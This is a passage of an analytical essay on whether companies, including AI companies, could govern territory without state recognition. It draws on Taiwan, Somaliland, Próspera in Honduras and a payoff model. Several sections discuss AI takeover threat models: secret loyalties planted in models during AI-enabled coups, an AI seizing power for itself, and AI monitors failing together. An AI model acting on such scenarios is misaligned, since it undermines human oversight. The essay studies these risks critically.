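About a dozen states, most of them small, have diplomatic relations with Taiwan. The United States ended its own on 1 January 1979, when it recognized the government in Beijing. That spring Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act to limit the effects. Under the Act, American laws that refer to foreign countries or governments apply to Taiwan. Taiwan can sue in American courts, it kept its property in the United States, and most of its agreements with Washington stayed in force. A private nonprofit corporation, the American Institute in Taiwan, does the work of an embassy. Many other countries have unofficial offices in Taipei that issue visas and promote trade.

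Taiwan trades on normal terms because the World Trade Organization admits customs territories as well as states, provided they run their own trade policy. Taiwan joined in January 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". WTO members had approved its entry one day after China's, in keeping with an understanding that China would be admitted first.

These arrangements provide most of what recognition would, but they all depend on other governments continuing to cooperate. Congress could repeal the Act. From 2009 to 2016, while Taiwan's relations with Beijing were fairly good, the World Health Organization invited Taiwan to observe its annual assembly. The invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a president Beijing distrusted.

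Governments cooperate with Taiwan partly because they want what it makes, including most of the world's advanced chips. A company with something equally valuable to sell might get similar treatment. But Taiwan had a working government, millions of citizens and decades of earlier recognition when Congress passed the Act, and a new company territory would have none of these.

Honduras is one of the countries that have ended diplomatic relations with Taiwan, switching to Beijing in 2023. Castro's *Nexo con EEUU y reforma del Estado marcan el primer mes* quotes an analyst who says the break hurt the Honduran shrimp industry. Nasry Asfura, who became president in January 2026, had promised to restore relations with Taiwan but had not done so after a month in office.

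### Somaliland

Somaliland declared independence from Somalia in 1991, as the Somali state collapsed. It has its own army, currency and passports, and it has twice handed power peacefully to an opposition candidate, most recently in 2024. By the standard of effective control, it has had a better claim to statehood than Somalia for much of that time.

Non-recognition hurts Somaliland's government mainly by making it harder to raise money. It can't borrow from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, which lend to member states, because Somaliland isn't a member. It also can't easily sell bonds abroad. Somaliland's traders have trouble getting bank credit for imports, so they rely heavily on money-transfer firms. Some foreign investors have come anyway. In 2016 DP World, a port operator owned by the government of Dubai, agreed to run the port of Berbera for 30 years and invest up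 to $442 million.

The political scientist Nicholas Eubank argued in 2012 that the lack of foreign aid had improved Somaliland's government. Its leaders depended on local taxpayers, above all the merchants who used the port of Berbera, so they had to bargain with them. If he is right, a government without recognition needs its subjects' cooperation more than a recognized one does, at least while it also needs their money.

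On 26 December 2025, Israel became the first UN member to recognize Somaliland. Somaliland opened an embassy in Jerusalem in June 2026, as JNS's *Somaliland opens embassy in Jerusalem* reports. By early November 2026, Israel's first ambassador had presented his credentials in Hargeisa, the capital, but no other UN member had recognized Somaliland, according to Africanews' *Israel's first ambassador presents credentials in Somaliland* (2026). Somalia, the Arab League and the African Union objected. Somalia's president alleged that Israel wanted a naval base in Somaliland. Somaliland officials have said they would be open to an Israeli base, but their president says no talks have taken place.

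Somaliland governed itself for more than three decades before Israel became the first UN member to recognize it, so good government was evidently not enough. Its location probably mattered more, because its coast faces Yemen, from which the Houthi movement had been firing missiles at Israel since 2023. Landlocked Ethiopia had also considered recognizing Somaliland in 2024 in return for access to the sea, but backed away after Somalia protested.

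Recognition by one state will not give a territory access to the big international lenders. Kosovo joined the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in 2009 without belonging to the United Nations, but by then about sixty states had recognized it, including the United States and most European Union members.

### Buying land without buying a government

Balaji Srinivasan's *The Network State* (2022) describes how a group with no territory could become a state. A founder gathers people online around a shared cause, and they learn to act together, for instance by bargaining as a bloc. They pool their money to buy houses and land in many countries. A public count of members, incomes and property, kept on a blockchain (a shared ledger that is hard to falsify), shows how large the group has become. Eventually an existing government recognizes it as a state.

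Srinivasan's definition of a network state ends with "diplomatic recognition from pre-existing states" because buying land does not give the network authority to govern it. A member who owns a house in Portugal still owes Portuguese taxes and has to obey the Portuguese police. Srinivasan thinks small countries might be willing to be the first to recognize a network state, since some have already made deals with private networks. Tuvalu, for instance, earns money from its .tv internet domain. But Tuvalu gave up no authority over its islands in that deal, and a network state would be asking for much more.

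Praxis is a would-be network state whose investors include Pronomos Capital, a fund backed by the technology investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. Its founder, Dryden Brown, said that he "went to Greenland to try to buy it" and found that the Greenlanders "do not want to be bought". They could not have sold him the land in the usual way, because nobody in Greenland owns land privately. People hold the right to use a plot, and only the governments of Greenland and Denmark could transfer the right to rule. Atal and colleagues report that technology billionaires, who had donated nearly $400 million to Trump's 2024 campaign, then encouraged his administration to acquire Greenland.

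In 2021 Nevada's governor, Steve Sisolak, proposed letting technology companies set up local governments with their own taxes, courts and school districts. To create one of these "Innovation Zones", a company would have to own at least 78 square miles of land and invest $1 billion. The idea came from Jeffrey Berns, a cryptocurrency millionaire whose firm had bought a large area of desert east of Reno. The county that governed the land opposed the plan and the public reaction was hostile. Sisolak soon backed down, and the county continued to govern the firm's land.

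Elon Musk's company SpaceX has had more success by seeking less autonomy. In May 2025 the few hundred voters around its launch site in Texas, most of them connected with the company, turned the area into an ordinary city called Starbase. The city can make local rules, but Texas can overrule them.

### The Honduran zones

Honduras went much further than Nevada. In 2009 the economist Paul Romer had proposed charter cities, new cities in poor countries that outsiders would run under better laws. The Honduran Congress passed a law for such zones, but the Supreme Court struck it down in October 2012. Two months later Congress removed four of the judges. In January 2013 it amended the constitution to permit a revised version, and it passed a detailed law later that year. PeaceLink's *Torna l'offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, which strongly opposes the zones, says they had autonomy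 over taxes, customs, courts, labor rules and policing. A government-appointed committee was supposed to supervise them.

Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán, became the best known of the three zones that opened. A company registered in Delaware started it in 2017 with about $120 million, some of it from Thiel, Andreessen and OpenAI head Sam Altman, according to la diaria's *Próspera*. Its chief executive, Erick Brimen, says that at its peak the zone had about 600 registered companies and 3,500 jobs.

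Xiomara Castro campaigned on abolishing the zones and won the presidency. Congress repealed the law in 2022, with votes from the parties that had created it. That December, the company began arbitration against Honduras and claimed $10.775 billion, about a third of the country's GDP that year.

On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras* reports that the decision was unanimous, but that the judges voted only 8 to 7 to make it retroactive. Legally, the zones had therefore never existed. The company points out that the ruling also protects investments and property acquired in good faith.

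Weeks later the municipality of Roatán closed the office in the zone belonging to a Texas firm that employed 37 Hondurans. The mayor said that it had no operating permit and had paid no local taxes. Próspera replied that the zone's own rules applied, and complained that a dozen police officers had tried to force their way in without a court order. La Prensa's *Próspera denuncia ataque ilegal contra empresa extranjera que opera bajo régimen Zede* quotes its statement at length. Próspera had private guards, whereas the British South Africa Company had an armed police force.

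In October 2025 the company cut its claim to $1.63 billion. The Honduran state attorney's office took the cut as proof that its legal position was strong. Revista EyN's *Próspera ZEDE redujo 85 % el monto reclamado en arbitraje contra Honduras* notes that the office did not explain the company's reasons. The company filed its full written case that month, so it may simply have needed a figure its experts could defend.

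### Próspera under a friendlier government

Asfura's election looked like good news for Próspera. He wanted foreign investment, President Trump had endorsed him, and his National Party had created the zones. In 2024, Castro's government had withdrawn Honduras from the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank body that was handling Próspera's claim. Asfura signed the treaty to rejoin it in March 2026, and Honduras became a member again on 16 August.

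The state attorney's office nevertheless said that month that it did not intend to settle the investors' claims for now. On 21 September it filed a criminal complaint for treason and usurpation of public functions against two of the zone's officials, Jorge Colindres and Alberto Hernández Franks. It alleged that Colindres had continued to act as a public authority after the Supreme Court's ruling. A few days before the complaint, Colindres had sworn in Hernández as the zone's "Civil Prosecutor", a post whose powers, according to the complaint, included forced tax collection and keeping public order (El Heraldo, *PGR acusa a dos figuras de ZEDE Próspera por traición*).

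It is hard to tell how much Próspera still governs. In June Hugo Noé Pino, a politician from Castro's party, had told junge Welt (*Warum gibt es dieses Projekt noch?*, 2026) that it was really an industrial park with no judges of its own, and that the national police could enter whenever they liked. Colindres evidently believed that the zone had more authority than that, but appointing a prosecutor does not mean that anyone will obey him.

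The company said it was not a party to the complaint and proposed talks the next day. It wanted to establish which rules now applied to its investment and then look for a settlement. It also promised to attract more than $1 billion in investment if Honduras let it operate. In October the state attorney, Dagoberto Aspra, said he was willing to listen but had to enforce the court's ruling. At the end of that month, companies in the zone were still doing business without the legal regime that had drawn them there, according to La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal*.

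### How Próspera could collect from Honduras

Próspera's claim rests mainly on CAFTA-DR, a free-trade agreement between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. Honduras promised in the agreement to treat American investors fairly and compensate them for expropriation, and it consented in advance to arbitrate disputes with them. Próspera can use these promises because it is an American company, but the governments that signed the agreement could change it for future investors.

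Honduras also promised to treat American investors as well as it treats investors from any other country. Brimen relies on this promise to claim the protections of a Honduran treaty with Kuwait, which he says protects existing investors' rights in the zones for at least 50 years. In a filing, Honduras Próspera also cites a legal stability agreement it signed with the state in March 2021.

The case then goes to a tribunal of three arbitrators. Each side normally picks one. Honduras refused for months to choose, but ICSID can appoint an arbitrator for a state that does not. Honduras then argued that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first. The tribunal rejected this in February 2025, partly because the Supreme Court had already upheld the repeal and a lawsuit would have been useless, according to Proceso Digital's *Honduras pierde primera batalla ante CIADI por demanda de Honduras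 Prospera Inc*. Leaving ICSID in 2024 did not help Honduras either, because a state cannot withdraw consent it has already given to a case.

Honduras may still defeat Próspera's claim. On 30 September 2026 a different ICSID tribunal dismissed a $460 million claim by a Mexican company, JLL Capital. Infobae's *Honduras evita pagar $460 millones tras fallo favorable en arbitraje internacional* (2026) explains that the trade agreement the company relied on did not protect investments in financial services. Próspera will also have to prove its losses. Juan Carlos Barrientos, a Honduran constitutional lawyer, accepts that Próspera has grounds for a claim but points out that nobody has seized its property. A lawyer quoted in El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) expects a decision in 2028. The losing side could then ask another panel to annul it, but only for serious faults,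 such as the tribunal exceeding its powers.

If Honduras lost and did not pay, the company could take a certified copy of the award to a court in any ICSID member state. Under the ICSID Convention, that court must treat the sum as if it were owed under a final judgment from one of its own country's courts, according to ICSID's *Recognition and Enforcement*. It may not reconsider who was right. Congress wrote this duty into American law, although Davin (2010) found that American courts had no uniform procedure for carrying it out.

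Próspera would then have to find commercial property that belonged to the Honduran state, in a country whose courts would let the company seize it. In a case about an award against Spain, the High Court of Australia distinguished recognizing an award from executing it, which means taking the debtor's property. The convention leaves in place each country's rules on the immunity of foreign state property, which usually protect embassies, military equipment and central bank reserves. Spain is far richer than Honduras and has more property abroad, yet it has left many awards unpaid for years.

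At each step Próspera relies on a state. It needs the United States for the treaty, the members of ICSID for a tribunal and courts, and whichever country holds Honduran money. None of them can give the zone back, because foreign courts have to enforce only the part of an award that orders payment. If everything went well, it would end up roughly where the British South Africa Company did in 1923, with a payment for territory it no longer governed.

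Pressure from Washington might get results sooner than the courts. Roger Stone, a longtime ally of Trump, argues in Stone Cold Truth's *Próspera Under Attack* that Honduras is wasting the goodwill it gained in Washington and should open settlement talks. His newsletter is openly partisan, but it shows that some of Próspera's supporters are looking to the US government for help.

### May a state hand its police powers to a developer?

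Fernando García Rodríguez, who led the Castro government's campaign against the zones, told la diaria that Próspera had tried to become "a state within another state". He meant it as an accusation, but some philosophers think such an arrangement could be justified.

The best recent defense of charter cities is Chiao's *Must States Do It Themselves?* (2026), which rejects the idea that only the state may suppress violence and enforce the law. Chiao argues that what matters is whether people's rights are protected. If a state consistently fails to protect them and somebody else could do it better, the state has a reason to voluntarily hand over the necessary powers, which could include policing and punishment, to a charter city run by a foreign government or a private developer. The argument had some force in Honduras, which had one of the highest murder rates in the world when its Congress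 passed the zone law.

The main objection to delegation is that it takes power away from the people who have to live under it. Citizens can vote out a government that runs the police badly, but a developer answers chiefly to its investors. Chiao replies that a state unable to protect its people's rights gives them little sovereignty or democracy to begin with, and that delegation can be a step toward both. This is a reasonable answer if the developer protects rights better than the state does and somebody can remove it if it stops doing so. But a state that cannot police a city may also be unable to supervise the company that does.

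Honduras's experience weakens the case for privately run territories. Congress removed judges before it passed the law allowing the zones, and in 2020 the villagers of Crawfish Rock, next to Próspera, protested that nobody had properly consulted them. When voters later elected a president who had promised to abolish the zones, the country faced a claim equal to a third of its annual output. Próspera's developer understandably wanted a 50-year guarantee, because few investors would build a city under rules that the next Congress could repeal. But the longer the guarantee lasts, the more it costs voters to take the powers back if the developer governs badly.

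## Could automation make outside recognition unnecessary?

Próspera could not defend or supply itself, so it had to rely on states to recover its money. A company with much more capable AI might guard its own territory and make what it needed there. Three works from 2025 argue that AI could let rulers govern without the people whose cooperation they now need. But a company would probably still need recognition unless it could also do without foreign suppliers and customers. The easier routes to independence mostly depend on recognition by some state.

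### Three arguments about rulers and their people

In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could let someone seize power with few human helpers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him rather than the law. Someone who helps build such systems could give them a secret loyalty that testers miss. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. Executives of an AI company would be well placed to plant a secret loyalty in a new model or hold it back, because they would have the model before any government did. But a coup gives the plotters control of an existing state, which already has embassies and treaties.

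*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower process that could happen without anyone plotting it. States have needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gave governments a reason to educate people and extend political rights. Governments also rely on most people paying taxes without being forced. If AI produced most of a country's output, the government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to care whether its citizens were productive or represented. Companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would help them grow richer still. In this account, states would survive but answer less to their citizens and more to the companies that fund them.

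Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this future to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people badly. A government funded by oil does not need an educated population to tax. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest that we will know the curse is taking hold when taxes on AI provide shares of revenue like those from oil. They expect AI companies to collect rents too, by selling intelligence to every other business, and to gain economic power that only states have had.

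A ruler who does not need his people may still look after them. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two countries with similar resource income per person. By 2010 Oman's child mortality had fallen to 9 per thousand births, while Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109. One explanation is that rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to reduce that fear.

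All three arguments are about a ruler's dependence on people at home, and oil states show why this differs from dependence on other countries. An oil state can neglect its citizens, but it still has to sell its oil abroad, to buyers who want their own courts to accept the seller's right to the oil. In March 2014 a militia that controlled the Libyan port of Es Sider loaded more than 200,000 barrels of crude onto a tanker, the *Morning Glory*. Other states still recognized the Libyan government, though it had lost control of the port. At its request, US Navy SEALs seized the ship off Cyprus, so the militia could not get the oil to a buyer.

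An AI company that made its money by selling intelligence could face the same problem, even though it would not need tankers. Its customers would pay through banks that states license, and most of its data would travel through cables that land on some state's coast.

### Could a company deter other states by force?

A company might not need anyone's recognition if it were strong enough to deter attack. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but catastrophic future in which AI and humanoid robots mean that a country's military power no longer depends on its population. In that future, a firm with a few hundred employees could in principle field an army, and it would have less need for legitimacy as a way to manage with fewer soldiers.

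Drago and Laine are more doubtful. They point out that advances in technology have raised the minimum industrial base for a modern army, which favors existing powers, though they allow that cheap drones and new tactics might let an outsider win. They also note that bronze, which was scarce, gave power to a small elite of charioteers, while iron later armed whole infantries. If automated weapons need scarce chips, the states that control those chips can keep a company from building many weapons. If cheap parts are enough, the company's neighbors can build the weapons too.

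A company could also threaten to withdraw its services instead of attacking. Carvalho writes that AI companies might be able to launch "the equivalent of national strikes on countries" by denying them access to critical applications. The threat could be powerful against a country with no other supplier. But the first company to carry it out would give every other government a strong reason to find a substitute.

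A company would also have to build its arsenal in some country, and that country's government could seize the factory before the weapons were ready. Many of the company's owners and engineers would have homes and bank accounts in other countries, where the police could arrest them and the courts could freeze their money.

The company would also have to trust its own weapons. One commenter in the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who seizes power with AI has to rely on it completely, because most people would oppose the plan and could not be used to keep the AI under control. The AI might then take power for itself. When Robert Clive's European officers turned on him in 1766, he could call on his sepoys. A company could use one AI system to watch another, but if it had trained both in the same way, both might fail at the same time.

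Even if the company solved all of this and no state dared attack it, it couldn't make anyone trade with it. North Korea has nuclear weapons, and most of the world recognizes it as a state, yet since 2017 the UN Security Council has capped its refined oil imports at 500,000 barrels a year. North Korea evades the cap, largely by smuggling and with help from Russia and China, but it remains very poor. Its weapons have protected the government from invasion without giving it normal access to foreign markets.

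### Could it make its own chips, energy and robots?

An embargo would do much less harm to a company that supplied itself. Several writers have imagined an economy that could run this way. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Scott Alexander's 2016 idea of automated corporations that form self-sufficient sectors, and Critch and Russell's "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another. The companies in a complete web would no longer need human workers or customers. Drago and Laine also think much of the economy could eventually run in loops that exclude human consumers.

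But these writers describe groups of companies, and a group still needs some way to enforce its bargains. A mining firm sells ore on credit because it expects a court to make the buyer pay. A single company that wanted to leave the state system would have to own every stage of production or persuade its suppliers to leave with it. Drago and Laine expect AI to be controlled by the companies that develop it, the states where they are based, and the firms that supply raw materials, chips, robots and electricity. They also expect landlords and energy companies to earn more than ever. An AI company would therefore have to buy much of what it needed from firms that had prospered under state protection and had little reason to give it up.

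Chips would probably be the hardest thing to make without outside suppliers. The most advanced ones require lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts. TSMC knows more about making advanced chips than anyone, but its first advanced factory in Arizona, announced in May 2020, did not begin volume production until late 2024, even with American subsidies, experienced staff from Taiwan and access to foreign equipment. A company under embargo would have none of these and would have to make the equipment itself as well as build the factory.

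More capable AI might shorten this work considerably, since it could design the machines and run the factory. But Drago and Laine expect robotics to slow the transformation of the physical world, because software cannot do all the necessary experiments. They add that slower progress makes it less likely that one company gets far ahead.

A company could become independent before it was self-sufficient. If its chips lasted six years and it could build a factory in five, it could run on its existing chips until the factory opened. But its rivals would be buying better chips every year, so it might survive an embargo and still lose the lead that had made independence possible. Starting out wealthy would not necessarily protect it. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs.

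*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption is especially doubtful for a company that breaks with states, because states could try to interrupt its progress with an embargo.

The company would need minerals too, and nearly all accessible deposits lie in some state's territory. Atal and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have backed KoBold, which is developing copper, cobalt and nickel mines in Greenland. KoBold also encouraged the Biden administration to subsidize private mining with climate funds. These investors want to control more of the supply chain, but so far they have sought government help to do so.

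### Could it sail under a small state's flag?

Shipowners have long paid small states for recognition. A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, and on the high seas other states can usually board it only with that state's consent. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register ships from all over the world. A private company in Virginia runs Liberia's registry.

An AI company could offer a small state far more money for a similar service. The state might register the company's floating data centers, give its staff diplomatic passports and sign treaties on its behalf. The company would then have access to courts and a friendly vote at the United Nations without persuading anyone to recognize it. This would work only if the state stayed friendly and could resist pressure from larger ones.

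Small states have often been unable to resist. In 2004 Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands each signed an agreement that made it easier for the United States to board ships under their flags if it suspected them of carrying weapons of mass destruction. They presumably cared more about good relations with Washington than about a few shipowners' objections. A state can also disown a ship. The *Morning Glory* flew a North Korean flag until North Korea said it had canceled the registration, which left the tanker without a nationality and removed a legal obstacle to boarding it.

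The next government might also cancel the deal. Atal and colleagues mention Madagascar's agreement with Daewoo, a South Korean company. According to reports in late 2008, Daewoo would lease about 1.3 million hectares of farmland. Anger over the deal helped bring down the president in March 2009, and his successor canceled it.

A company could reduce that risk by providing most of the government's income, so that no successor could afford to expel it. By Drago and Laine's reasoning, such a government would have little incentive to look after its citizens, who might then try to overthrow it. The company would have to help keep the government in power, a much larger role than paying to operate under its flag.

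### Could it move to orbit?

In an essay in the same forum, Sarah Logan lists the colonization of space among the ways technology billionaires hope to avoid paying taxes to states. The idea has some practical appeal because satellites can run on sunlight and no state owns the space they occupy. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for approval to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centers.

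SpaceX had to ask because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes a state internationally responsible for what its private companies do in space and requires it to authorize and continually supervise them. The state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. The treaty also bars states from claiming territory in space, so no government could grant a company land on the moon the way the Sultan of Brunei granted Sarawak.

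One American company did put satellites into orbit without permission. In December 2017 the FCC refused to license four tiny satellites built by Swarm Technologies because it feared they would be too small to track reliably. An Indian rocket carried them into orbit the next month anyway. Swarm later agreed to pay $900,000 and accept closer oversight. It had little choice, because it was based in California and needed FCC licenses for the radio service it planned to sell.

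A more determined company might move to a country that had not joined the treaty and launch from there. Then no government would have a treaty duty to supervise it. But it would still need rockets, radio stations on the ground and customers on Earth. It would also need to replace its satellites as they wore out, and Starlink's last only about five years. A state that could stop those launches could eventually shut down an orbital data center. Jamming the signals or shooting the satellites down would be faster, and a company without a state behind it could not easily object.

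Moving to orbit therefore makes a company more dependent on factories and launch sites on the ground, at least until it can build things in space. Carvalho retells an animated story in which a superintelligent yogurt demands a 100-year lease on Ohio and threatens to take its knowledge to China if refused. It later gains supreme power over the United States, and only then builds a space agency and leaves. Carvalho interprets the yogurt as the human elite that will emerge from the AI revolution. The order of events is plausible, because a company could reach space much more easily if it already controlled a government.

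### Could it control a state from within?

Alina Utrata, who also contributed to the forum by Atal and colleagues, argues that technology companies are doing something new when they capture states, not when they try to leave them. She sees charter cities and private islands as old colonial politics, and compares them with James Brooke's rule in Sarawak. Companies have also long captured governments by lobbying, donating to campaigns and threatening to invest elsewhere, but these methods all depend on getting an official to do something. A company that runs a state's computer systems can switch them off or change what they do without persuading anyone.

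Her two main examples are Starlink in Ukraine, where the facts remain in dispute, and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led in early 2025. His team took over computer systems at several federal agencies and locked employees out. According to court documents that Utrata cites, people working with DOGE could read and change Treasury code that controls payments for Medicaid, Social Security and tax refunds. Whoever controls that code could block congressionally approved spending without winning a vote in Congress.

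Many governments have handed over similar systems by contract. Amazon said in 2020 that it provided cloud computing to more than 6,000 government agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. Logan says that Indonesia has moved its entire immigration service to Amazon's cloud. Atal argues that technology founders can use such power politically more easily than other executives, because many hold special shares that let them keep control of their companies over other investors' objections.

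Utrata does not think corporate capture is always bad. She draws on the political theorist David Ciepley, who points out that guilds and self-governing cities were corporations too, and that some of them pushed monarchies toward more democratic government. She objects to today's technology companies because only shareholders have a vote, and in some firms the founder can outvote the rest.

Musk's DOGE team got into those systems with the president's backing, which weakens the episode as evidence of capture. In February 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred DOGE from the Treasury's payment records. On 5 June, after Musk had left the government and the two men had fallen out, Trump threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA used to take astronauts to the space station, but he withdrew the threat within hours.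 Trump did not carry out his either. Each man could have hurt the other badly, which looks more like mutual dependence than capture.

Carvalho expects states to have some control over AI companies. He thinks governments, wanting economic growth and fearing their rivals, will give these companies special legal treatment and then bring them into the security state through public-private partnerships. He notes that Henry Ford's car factories built bombers in the Second World War. A public-private partnership might make a company very powerful but not independent of the state.

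A company that gained full control of a government would not need to win recognition from scratch, as Leopold had to for the Congo. Other governments might disapprove, but they already recognize the state, and most would eventually deal with whoever ran it. The company would inherit the state's treaties, its borders and its right to borrow from the International Monetary Fund.

A company that controls a state from within, or rents a small state's flag, still relies on recognition. It acts through a government that others already accept, as the East India Company did with the nawabs of Bengal. If either plan worked, it would show that a company could get recognition indirectly. A company would show that it did not need recognition only if it could defend and supply itself, on Earth or in orbit.

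### A worked example

A simple model shows why automating labor might not make independence more attractive. Suppose a company earns a yearly profit of π while states recognize it and trade with it. If it declares independence and states keep trading with it, it gains an extra g a year, perhaps because it no longer pays taxes. But with probability p they cut it off, and then it has only what it can produce for itself, worth s, and has to spend d on defense.

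If the company stays, it gets π for certain. If it leaves, it gets π + g with probability 1 − p and s − d with probability p. Leaving pays on average if

(1 − p)(π + g) + p(s − d) > π,

which simplifies to

(1 − p)g > p(π − s + d).

The left side is the expected gain from independence, and the right side is the expected loss from a cutoff. The company should therefore leave only if p is below g / (g + π − s + d). The table gives this limit for four cases, with amounts in billions of dollars a year.

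| Case | π | g | s | d | Independence pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 20 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.29 |
| Labor automated, same gain | 45 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Labor automated, gain grows with profit | 45 | 22.5 | 0 | 5 | 0.31 |
| Labor and supply automated | 45 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 0.50 |

Before automation, the company would gain 10 from a successful exit and lose 25 from a cutoff, so it should leave if the chance of a cutoff is below 10/35, or 0.29. Automating its labor saves 25 a year in wages and raises its profit to 45. The company can earn that profit only while others trade with it, so it would now lose 50 from a cutoff and should leave only if the chance of one is below 10/60, or 0.17.

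That result depends on what the company gains by leaving. The gain from escaping a rule that costs 10 a year to follow stays the same as profits rise, but the gain from escaping a tax grows with profits. A profit of 20 after a tax of 10 implies a tax rate of one-third, and at that rate a company that kept 45 would be paying 22.5. The limit then returns to about where it started. It is slightly higher, at 0.31, only because the cost of defense has not grown with profits and the tax.

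Automating supply has a much larger effect. If the company can produce 40 of its 45 by itself, a cutoff costs it only 5 in lost profit and 5 for defense. This total of 10 equals the gain from leaving, so independence pays if the probability of a cutoff is below 0.5. With the larger gain of 22.5, it pays if the probability is below 0.69. An automated company with a gain of 10 would have to produce 25 of its 45 by itself just to be as willing to leave as it was before automation.

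Cheap robot soldiers make little difference. If defense cost nothing, the limit for the company that had automated only its labor would rise from 0.17 to 0.18. Defense is a small part of what that company stands to lose. Most of the loss is lost trade, which soldiers cannot replace.

In the model, the company pays for defense only after a cutoff, which would probably be too late. If it had to pay from the start, the limit would fall to 0.17 before automation and to 0.33 with labor and supply automated. The model also covers only a single year. If a permanent cutoff had a 5 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of one within ten years would be about 40 percent, which is above every limit in the table except the last.

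A cutoff is also rarely complete, as the cases of Anthropic and Taiwan show. The model leaves out such partial losses, and also the possibility that states might do something worse, such as bombing the data centers or arresting the owners. It also treats what the company makes for itself as if it were money. A billion dollars' worth of robots is worth that much to owners who want to build more robots, but less to shareholders who want money to spend outside the company, for example on a mortgage in London.

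The most serious omission is that p can change with the size of the company's gain. When a company leaves to avoid taxes, its gain is the state's loss, so a larger gain gives the state a stronger reason to punish it. When the gain grew to 22.5, the limit rose to 0.31, but the chance of a cutoff would probably have risen too. A state that depended on the company for much of its revenue might try especially hard to stop it from leaving, but if that failed, the state might prefer a bargain to a cutoff that would leave it with nothing.

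Self-sufficiency would also change p. An embargo would do little harm to a company that could produce most of what it needed, so states would have less reason to impose one. They might give up and trade with the company. But if they thought it was dangerous, they would have to consider force, and a company that had planned only for an embargo could lose everything it had built.
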